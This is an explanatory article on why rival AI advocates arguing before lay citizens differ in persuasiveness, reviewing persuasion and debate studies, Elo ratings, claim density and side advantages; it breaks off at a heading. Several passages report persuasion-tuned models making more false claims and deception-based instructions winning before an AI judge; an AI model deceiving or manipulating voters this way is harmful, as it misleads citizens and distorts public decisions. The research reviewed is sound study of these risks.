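# Unequal persuasive strength among rival AI advocates arguing before lay citizens

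## What makes one AI advocate stronger than another?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for almost any position on request. An AI advocate is a model given a side to argue, whether or not it would take that side if asked for its view. Two AI advocates may argue opposite sides of a public question before lay judges, who have no expertise in the question and who then rate, decide or vote. One advocate may well be more persuasive than the other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that persuasion decides many elections, laws and investments, and that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival that has a stronger case. Equal access to AI would not entirely remove this worry, because the companies that build the models could still favor one side by deciding which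 positions their models will argue for.

Suppose a town is considering a charge for driving into its centre. Advocate A argues for the charge and Advocate B against it, with equal time, before 100 residents. Afterwards, 60 residents favour the charge and 40 oppose it. This result doesn't establish that A is the stronger advocate. It could be luck, since if every vote were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 would occur about once in eighteen meetings. If the town repeated the meeting with new residents and kept getting 60 in favour, there would still be four quite different possible explanations.

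### Four explanations for one vote

Advocate A may argue better than its rival whichever side it takes, which is advocate skill. Or the charge may be easier to argue for than against, whoever is arguing, which is a side advantage. That advantage may come from the merits of the case: if the charge really would clear the streets at little cost, good arguments for it are easier to find and harder to rebut. The part of a side advantage that comes from the position being correct is its truth advantage. The rest may come from a vivid example or a familiar slogan. Finally, 60 residents may have favoured the charge before anyone spoke.

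The possible explanations can be narrowed down with both a poll before the meeting and a second meeting, with similar residents, in which the advocates swap sides. The invented figures below give the number of residents who favour the charge.

| Main cause | Before the arguments | A for, B against | B for, A against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Side advantage | 50 | 60 | 60 |
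| Advocate skill | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Real results would mix these patterns. The table also has no row for the merits of the positions, because swapping the advocates cannot show whether a position is easy to argue because it is right or for some other reason.

Organisers of human debates have long polled the audience before the debate as well as after it. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studies 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, where small teams of experts argue over a motion and the side whose share of the vote grows more between the two polls wins. In a debate over whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the side for the motion gained 20 points and the side against gained 5, with both winning over undecided voters.

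This rule removes a popular side's head start, but prior beliefs still affect the result because people who already agree have less room to move. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team compared AI with human persuaders, each talking to one person at a time, the AI systems' lead was 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. The gap between the same two advocates can therefore be large before a hostile audience and small before a friendly one.

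The merits of an argument are harder to measure. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to do so in *Winning on the Merits*, using 118 debates from the same series. Their statistical model combined features of style, such as questions, numbers and pronouns, with a hidden strength for each topic in a debate, estimated separately for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for instance, the execution of innocent people helps the abolitionists however either side phrases it. The model picked the winner 73.7% of the time with topic strength included, against 66.1% with style alone, so content evidently matters. But the model learned which topics were strong partly from which side won, so "strong" here means persuasive to these audiences. People who rated the topics without knowing the outcomes also rated more of the winners' topics as strong (44.4% against 30.1% for the losers). This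 makes the finding less circular, but it doesn't show that the winners' arguments were sound.

An advocate's skill can also depend on which side it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which answer each of four AI models preferred on moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate one another on both sides. The models won more often when they argued for the answer they already preferred. Another AI model judged the debates, so we don't know whether residents would respond the same way. If they would, A might be the better advocate for the road charge and B the better advocate against it, with neither stronger in general.

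### Two families of experiment

Most of what researchers know about AI advocates comes from two kinds of study, and they measure different things.

In a persuasion experiment, one advocate talks to each person and tries to move that person toward a fixed position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If residents who talked with A about the road charge end at 58 on average and the control group ends at 50, A's persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. The number of votes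 changed per 100 residents may differ from 8, because residents who move from 20 to 28 still oppose the charge, while a small shift among people near the middle of the scale can change many votes.

Researchers use a control group to measure how much people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the argument. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots shift people's views on policy proposals, gave its control group a chat about travel. Six of the test's twelve topics concerned interactions between people and chatbots, and just talking to a chatbot might have changed opinions on those topics.

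Experiments that randomly assign people to advocates can isolate skill very cleanly if the advocates argue the same side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI this way, with all of them arguing against a higher minimum wage or in favour of in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Because the models argued only one side of each issue, the design can compare advocates but not positions. The larger limitation is that no opposing advocate replies. If one forecast the meeting by subtracting B's effect against the charge from A's effect in favour of it, one would be assuming that rebuttal changes nothing and that the two effects simply add.

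Debate experiments test an AI advocate against an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two AI models a science-fiction story and a question about it, and assigned each model one of two answers. The models argued for three rounds, each writing its argument before it could see the other's argument for that round. A judge who had not read the story then chose an answer. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Having the debaters write simultaneously matters because speaking order can affect the result. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used an AI judge, the later speaker had a significant advantage when one debater could reply to the other within a round. If B always spoke last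 at a public meeting, speaking order would be another cause of unequal persuasiveness, separate from skill, side, merits and prior beliefs.

A judge's choice after a debate doesn't show how much the debate changed their view. One way to measure the change is to question the judges beforehand, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with human judges and questions about little-known science and technology. After a debate, the judges were right 57.6% of the time, which on its own looks hardly better than a coin toss, but they had been right only 41.3% of the time before it.

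Both debaters in that study were copies of the same model, as were the debaters in the matches Khan's team used to compute judges' accuracy. These debates with human judges therefore show how people choose between equals. Khan's team also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of unequal strength, but the judge was an AI model. Persuasion experiments show how people respond to advocates of differing strength, but only one at a time. None of these studies combines the conditions of the road-charge meeting, where unequal advocates argue against each other before a human audience.

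Researchers also have to be careful about what they ask, because judging who argued better is different from changing one's mind. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found a correlation of only .41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so an advocate's score on an agreement scale is a poor guide to turnout or signatures. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also notes that researchers pay people to sit down with a chatbot, whereas outside the laboratory the hard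 part is getting their attention at all.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

The basic score in a debate is the win rate, the share of judgments that go to a given advocate. In the road-charge meeting A's win rate is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. Since some positions are easier to defend, Khan and colleagues have the debaters swap sides and average the two results. If the charge again gets 60 votes when B argues for it, A has won only 40 that time, and A's average is 0.5. The two advocates are level, and the apparent lead belonged to the position. (Averaging removes the side advantage from the comparison; estimating how large it is takes a further step.)

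Win rates become awkward once there are many advocates, because beating a weak opponent 60% of the time means less than beating a strong one 60% of the time. Researchers therefore borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each advocate gets a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected win rate:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the time, or 64%. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. By the same formula, an average win rate of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. Khan's team chose the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to those in the tournament. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

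This probability applies to a single judgment, but a vote combines the judgments of many people. If each of 100 residents independently sided with A with probability 0.6, A would win a majority in about 97 out of 100 meetings. Neighbours who hear the same exchange don't judge independently, so the true figure would be lower, but a modest advantage with individuals can still become a large advantage in a vote.

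An Elo rating also depends on who the judges are. Khan's team obtained different ratings for the same debates when they changed the AI judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges from Google's Gemini family rated the older model GPT-3.5 lower than one would expect from its general abilities. A ranking by AI judges is thus weak evidence of how a town's residents would rank the same advocates.

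### Reasons, manipulation and questions without an answer key

These scores don't depend on how an advocate won. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which leaves people free to examine the case and reject it. Manipulation bypasses their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In this usage, which dates back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), "persuasion" covers both. The border between the two is not sharp. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that a test of "bypassing rationality" misses some manipulation and wrongly includes innocent cases, such as the mental shortcuts people use to make ordinary decisions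 without conscious thought.

Measures of attitude change mix the two, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Win rates do too, because A's win rate rises by the same amount whether it wins the road-charge debate with a real traffic figure or an invented one. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions for an AI model over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often before an AI judge. In the run they describe, instructions built on rationality led early, but instructions built on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

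Khan's story questions have an answer key, so a researcher can count correct judgments and measure the truth advantage by rating each debater separately when it argues for correct and for incorrect answers. A vote on the road charge has no answer key. Parts of the dispute are factual, such as how much traffic would fall or how much money the charge would raise. But residents must also weigh cleaner air against the cost to people who have to drive to work. A commuter and a parent of an asthmatic child may agree on all the facts and still vote differently without either being mistaken. Carro's 2025 study used questions of this kind, so it could report who won but not whether the judges were right.

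Without an answer key, an AI's influence can still be compared with what people conclude under good conditions. *DeliberationBench* uses past deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a sample of citizens gives opinions before and after reading balanced briefings and discussing them. The benchmark tests whether a conversation with an AI moves people in a similar direction. Its evidence also comes from one AI at a time. A close match would be reassuring about the AI's influence only to the extent that one trusts the poll, whose organisers also had to decide what counted as a balanced briefing.

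## How much do AI systems differ in persuasive power, and why?

Each side in the road-charge dispute could choose its own AI model, train it further and write its instructions. Researchers have measured how much each choice adds to an advocate's persuasiveness, but nearly all their experiments test an advocate with no reply from the other side.

### Size, training and instructions

The widest comparison is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models, from very small ones to the largest commercial systems of the time. To test the effect of size fairly, the researchers trained freely available models of different sizes in the same way to hold a conversation. Among these, persuasive effect rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing used to build the model.

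The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasive power among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although the researchers believed both of those models were considerably larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of only 8.6 points. The two versions were probably the same size, so the gap between them (3.5 points in a direct comparison) presumably came from OpenAI's later training. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points.

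The team also trained models specifically to persuade, which raised the persuasive effect by as much as 51%. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness. The second method used a reward model, a separate AI that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the advocate drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to that of the commercial models. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's drafts may be too similar for the choice between them to make much difference.

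Instructions also made a difference. Models told simply to "be as persuasive as you can" had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, a gain of 27% and the largest from any of the eight strategies. The simple instruction worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use: moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens sympathetically. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

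The researchers then estimated that an advocate combining the best model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in the study. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. With the technology of early 2025, one campaign could therefore have had an advocate about 6 points stronger than another's just by choosing the model, training and instructions more carefully.

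### The loss of accuracy

Much of this extra persuasiveness came with more false claims. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

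This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the team told a large open model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is a comparison across all the study's conditions. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making more claims.

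The imitation training raised accuracy by about 5 points and left persuasiveness unchanged, so a more accurate advocate isn't necessarily a less persuasive one. But listeners may give an advocate little credit for accuracy. In a 2026 study of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If Advocate B exaggerates the harm a road charge would do to shops, residents may not notice unless someone points it out.

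### AI against skilled humans

That 2026 study, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and other institutions, also helps in judging how large the differences between advocates are. In 18,978 text conversations, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views, mostly on British policy questions. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. For the policy questions, they gave the AI models the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in 2025.

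| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

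The tournament began with 1,154 people, and the study kept roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best persuader won £1,000. Even so, the gap in persuasiveness between the AI and the elite debaters was larger than the gap between the elite debaters and ordinary workers.

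The researchers found no individual who matched the AI. They estimated each person's persuasive effect separately, with two estimates for each debater who later returned for coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. The AI also did better at raising money. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. The researchers measured all these effects immediately after the conversation. When they contacted participants again months later, most of the effect on attitudes had faded.

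Perhaps the debaters simply needed to learn from the AI. To find out, the researchers invited them back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also see which of their own earlier conversations had changed people's minds, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 in the table pools several experiments.)

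### The throttling test

The transcripts showed part of the difference. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore asked whether the AI would still win if it had to write at a human pace.

They first had the AI wait before sending each message, with delays that averaged 92 seconds. Shortening the messages was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely. The team dealt with this by correcting the limit every day:

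Next word limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and M is the average length so far. If the target were 51 words and the model had averaged 60 after 40% of the conversations, the next limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average would then be 51 if the model kept to that limit. In the experiment, the throttled AI averaged 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59.

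The researchers then randomly assigned people to talk with the throttled AI, the unrestricted AI or a coached debater. The throttled AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted version. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points lower, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of just under 2 points. Early quitting does not explain the lost lead, because both versions of the AI exchanged about the same number of messages with each person.

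### Is it the number of claims?

The researchers attribute the AI's lead largely to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in a conversation. If this is right, Advocate A could beat Advocate B at persuading residents about the road charge mainly by giving them more facts about traffic, pollution and bus fares in the same few minutes.

Several results support this explanation. On a 100-point scale, people rated the throttled AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted version for its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Their ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in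 persuasive effect between AI and humans. Similarly, each extra claim in the 2025 study was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

This evidence does not prove that making more claims makes an AI more persuasive, because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The throttling test changed the length of messages, the delay between them and the number of claims at the same time. A resident who gets 50 words and then waits a minute and a half has more time to think of objections than one who gets 300 words at once. The slower pace might therefore have reduced the AI's effect even if it had made as many claims.

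The debaters' own results also don't fully fit the explanation. The reported increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies that they made roughly three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The throttled AI made about 12 and did no better, although it should have if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive individually, or the debaters had other strengths that made up for making fewer.

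Even if claim density causes persuasion, it's unclear how. Hackenburg's team lists three possibilities. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If residents are mainly impressed by the length of the list, a rival might undo much of the effect by showing that a few of the claims are wrong. If each claim persuades separately, the rival would have to answer most of them, which takes far more time. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from an experiment with only one advocate, but a rule that limited both sides to short, slow replies might narrow the gap between them whichever is right.

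### Differences between leading models

Most campaigns will choose between commercial models, so differences between them matter most in practice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven of them in two experiments. In the second experiment, run in November 2025, 6,157 Americans either talked to one of four models or joined a control group. Each model argued against the person's existing view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants, so it argued both sides of each issue with different people. The researchers measured the change in the share of people who supported the model's side, so the percentage points are not comparable with those on Hackenburg's agreement scale.

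Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied a lot between issues and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage are more precise, and the order was the same. On that issue, the gap between Claude (16.7) and Grok (10.7) is too large to put down to chance, but the differences between models next to each other in the ranking could be due to chance.

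However, the order changed completely depending on the instructions. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the facts-and-evidence instruction from Hackenburg's 2025 study.

| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Facts and evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

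GPT-5 was the strongest of the four with one instruction and the weakest with the other. The researchers had seen a similar drop with the older GPT-4.1. If both sides in the road-charge dispute used GPT-5 with different instructions, their advocates could differ more in persuasive power than Claude and Grok did on average.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim-density explanation, because asking for more facts should have helped every model. In the benchmark study, an AI model rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain instruction. These ratings can't settle what makes a model persuasive, because an advocate may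 propose action only once the other person is already being persuaded, and because a rating of how prominently a conversation features evidence is different from a count of its claims. The experiment does show that facts-first instructions are not the best choice for every model.

### The 2025 comparison with campaign videos

Earlier results were much less impressive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported in-state tuition for undocumented students. The second compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot changed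 no more people's positions than the advertisements did, and the advertisements were slightly more persuasive on a five-point agreement scale.

Three of the same researchers later produced the March 2026 benchmark, in which the newer models clearly beat the advertisements. On tuition, the four models in its first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 is an adjusted result from the researchers' earlier study, because a technical fault left the new video blank.

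Better models may be one reason for the change, but the instructions also differed. In the 2025 study, the researchers told the chatbot to listen actively, show understanding and build rapport, much like the deep canvassing that did poorly in Hackenburg's experiments. The newer chatbots also wrote far more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the benchmark's first experiment and 757 in its second, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 study. The 2025 result therefore shows that a chatbot has no automatic advantage over a short video, but it is weak evidence about what a recent model with good instructions can do.

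Results from different years are hard to compare. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. Most of the variation between studies came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Knowing the audience

One advocate may also know more than the other about its audience. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in an experiment where, unusually, the people being persuaded also had to argue back. Each of the 900 participants took an assigned side in a ten-minute written debate against either another participant or GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment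 and political affiliation.

Without personal data about the participant it was debating, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a human. With that data, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in a debate between two humans. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't. Giving both sides the same information about an audience could therefore widen the gap between them if only one side knows how to use it.

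The size of the benefit of personalisation is uncertain. The 81% estimate has a confidence interval from 26% to 161%, and the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data only just reached statistical significance. Hackenburg's much larger 2025 study found an average gain from personalisation of 0.43 points, on top of an effect of 8.5 points. None of the methods it tested, including training models on people's demographic details and their own explanations of their views, added more than 1 point. The results may differ because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. An advocate with so little space may benefit more from knowing which argument to choose, while one that can write hundreds of words can include several. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the larger study is the better guide to conversations of normal length.

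In a public meeting, personal data would be even less useful, because all 100 residents hear the same speech. It would matter more if each side also had its advocate talk to residents individually beforehand.

### Who can get a strong advocate?

A small model can be trained to be a strong advocate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to improve a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and train a model of this kind, and the restrictions companies place on their commercial models would not apply.

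Training the reward model, however, took tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. A rich campaign could pay to collect similar data, but a small one is unlikely to have any. The same team kept most of the transcripts from its 2026 study private, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Getting people to talk to the advocate costs money too. Chen's team spent about $200 on social media advertisements and got 55 conversations with a chatbot. From this and two other recruitment methods, they estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while the videos would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts.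 Using the panel's median estimate of 14% instead would lower the videos' cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. The videos could also reach many more people.

Some campaigns already use AI for text messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that one supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million messages, which led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. People in the industry say Republicans have adopted the technology faster than Democrats. A Republican strategist said this was because AI's environmental impact and effect on jobs are more awkward issues for Democrats. If that is right, two parties with equal access to AI could still have unequal advocates because one is less willing to use it.

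Cheap AI can also help the weaker side. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than a small campaign's volunteers could. However, Tadepalli, writing after the November elections, found no evidence that AI's persuasive power in experiments had carried over into real campaigns.

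A campaign also has trouble finding out which AI advocate is strongest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Published rankings soon go out of date, and GPT-5's results show that a ranking made with one set of instructions may not hold for another. A campaign with enough money can test several models and instructions on samples of voters and keep the best combination, while a residents' group opposing the road charge would probably have to guess.

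## Are some positions easier to argue than others?

Some positions are easier to argue than others, and the clearest evidence comes from competitive debating, where tournaments publish how often each side won. Teams debate a statement called a motion, and a draw decides which team defends it (the government) and which attacks it (the opposition). Strong teams should therefore be on each side about equally often, so if one side wins most of the debates on a motion, the motion or the format probably favours that side. These debates are between human teams before experienced judges, so the results can show that side advantages exist, but not how large they would be for AI advocates before lay judges.

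### Win records by side

One tournament's *Motion Statistics* page lists 13 debates over whether to regret the rise of ghost kitchens, which cook only for delivery. The government side won 3 and the opposition won 10. If the motion had favoured neither side, one would expect 6.5 wins each. The chi-squared test measures how far the results are from that expectation. For each side, one squares the difference between actual and expected wins, divides by the expected wins, and adds the two results:

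(3 − 6.5)² / 6.5 + (10 − 6.5)² / 6.5 = 3.77

A balanced motion would give a value at least this high about 5% of the time (p = 0.052). The value falls between the thresholds for significance at the 10% level (2.71) and the 5% level (3.84), so the tournament labels the motion "imbalanced at 10% level". The test is only approximate with so few debates, and an exact calculation gives a probability of about 9%.

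In the same tournament, the government side won 12 of 15 debates about exporting Western urban planning to developing cities, which gives a chi-squared value of 5.4 (p = 0.02). But ten motions in the preliminary rounds had enough debates to test, and about one balanced motion in ten will cross the 10% threshold by chance. Two of the ten crossed it, which is only weak evidence of imbalance.

The debaters were not obviously better at spotting the easier side. Teams could veto motions they didn't want to debate, and government teams cast 9 of the 13 vetoes against the urban planning motion, even though the government side usually won when that motion was debated.

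Larger tournaments give clearer results. The *Motion Statistics* page of the 2023 World Universities Debating Championship covers 64 debates on each motion in the main rounds. Each debate has two teams on each side, and a team scores one point for every team it beats, so the average is 1.5. In debates on whether friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests, opposition teams averaged 1.92 points and government teams 1.08. Opposition teams got an average of 0.5 points from beating each other and the other 1.42 from beating the two government teams, so an opposition team beat a government team about 71% of the time. If the motion were balanced, the chance of a gap this wide would be less than one in a million.

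The other eight motions were closer. Across all nine, the opposition averaged 1.60 points and the government 1.40. Opposition speakers reply to government speakers and have the last word, so some of their advantage may come from speaking order rather than the positions they defended.

### Separating skill from side

With 64 debates, differences in skill between teams largely average out. A town with only two AI advocates has to estimate the effects of skill and side together. The usual method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a 70% chance of winning has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

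Call the two advocates i and j, and let A now stand for the side in favour of the road charge and B for the side against it. The log-odds that i, arguing side A, beats j are:

skill(i) − skill(j) + side term

When the advocates swap, the side term counts against i, and the log-odds that i wins are:

skill(i) − skill(j) − side term

Suppose advocate i wins 70% of the votes against advocate j when arguing side A and 55% when arguing side B. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum is the skill gap, 0.52, and half their difference is the side term, 0.32. Multiplying by 174 converts log-odds into Elo points, so i is about 91 points stronger than j, and arguing side A adds about 56 points. If the two advocates were equally skilled, side A would win 58% of the votes.

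The number of percentage points a side advantage adds depends on how close the contest is, because an advocate that already wins nearly every vote has little left to gain. The side term of 0.32 adds 8 points to an advocate's share in an even contest but less than 3 points if that advocate would have won 90% anyway. The estimates also require many votes. Even if 100 residents voted independently at each of the two meetings, the margin of error on the side term would be about 0.29, so the town could barely distinguish the term from zero.

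The side term also picks up any leaning the residents had before the meeting, so the town still needs a poll beforehand.

The formula also assumes that an advocate is equally skilled on both sides, which is a harder problem. Suppose both models argue better for the charge because both would favour it if asked, and call this bonus m. Then i has the bonus in the first meeting and j has it in the second, so the calculated side term is side + m. The town would conclude that the charge is easy to defend, when part of the advantage comes from a preference the models share. If the models had opposite preferences of equal strength, both would have the bonus in one meeting and neither in the other, and it would cancel out. Swapping sides cannot distinguish an easy position from one that both advocates favour, so the town would need to bring in other advocates, such as people, to find out.

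### Positions that the models favour

The main evidence for such a bonus comes from Carro and colleagues, who found that all four of their models did better before an AI judge when they argued for the answer they already preferred. The researchers began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answers stayed consistent when the questions were reworded. Some of these were real dilemmas, but others were easy, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam.

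The models probably didn't argue better in those debates. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended it. (Random verdicts would give about 60%, because one answer always gets at least half of them.) Under the Elo formula, an 84.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 295 points. The strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, was only 199 points ahead of the weakest, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the position appears to have mattered more than the debater on these questions.

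The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced the results. The judge was a similar model and may well have shared the debaters' views on many questions. If so, a debater arguing for the position it preferred was often also arguing for the one the judge preferred, and would have won more often without arguing any better.

Another of their results fits this explanation. A different AI compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its preferred answer. It rated the arguments against that answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though that side won less often. The researchers suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more elaborate reasoning.

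Speaking second was usually an advantage in these experiments. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which one could reply to the other within a round, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than the roughly 145 expected by chance. The skill formula would therefore need another term for speaking second, and a fair comparison has to swap the speaking order as well as the sides.

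### Candidates and a ballot measure

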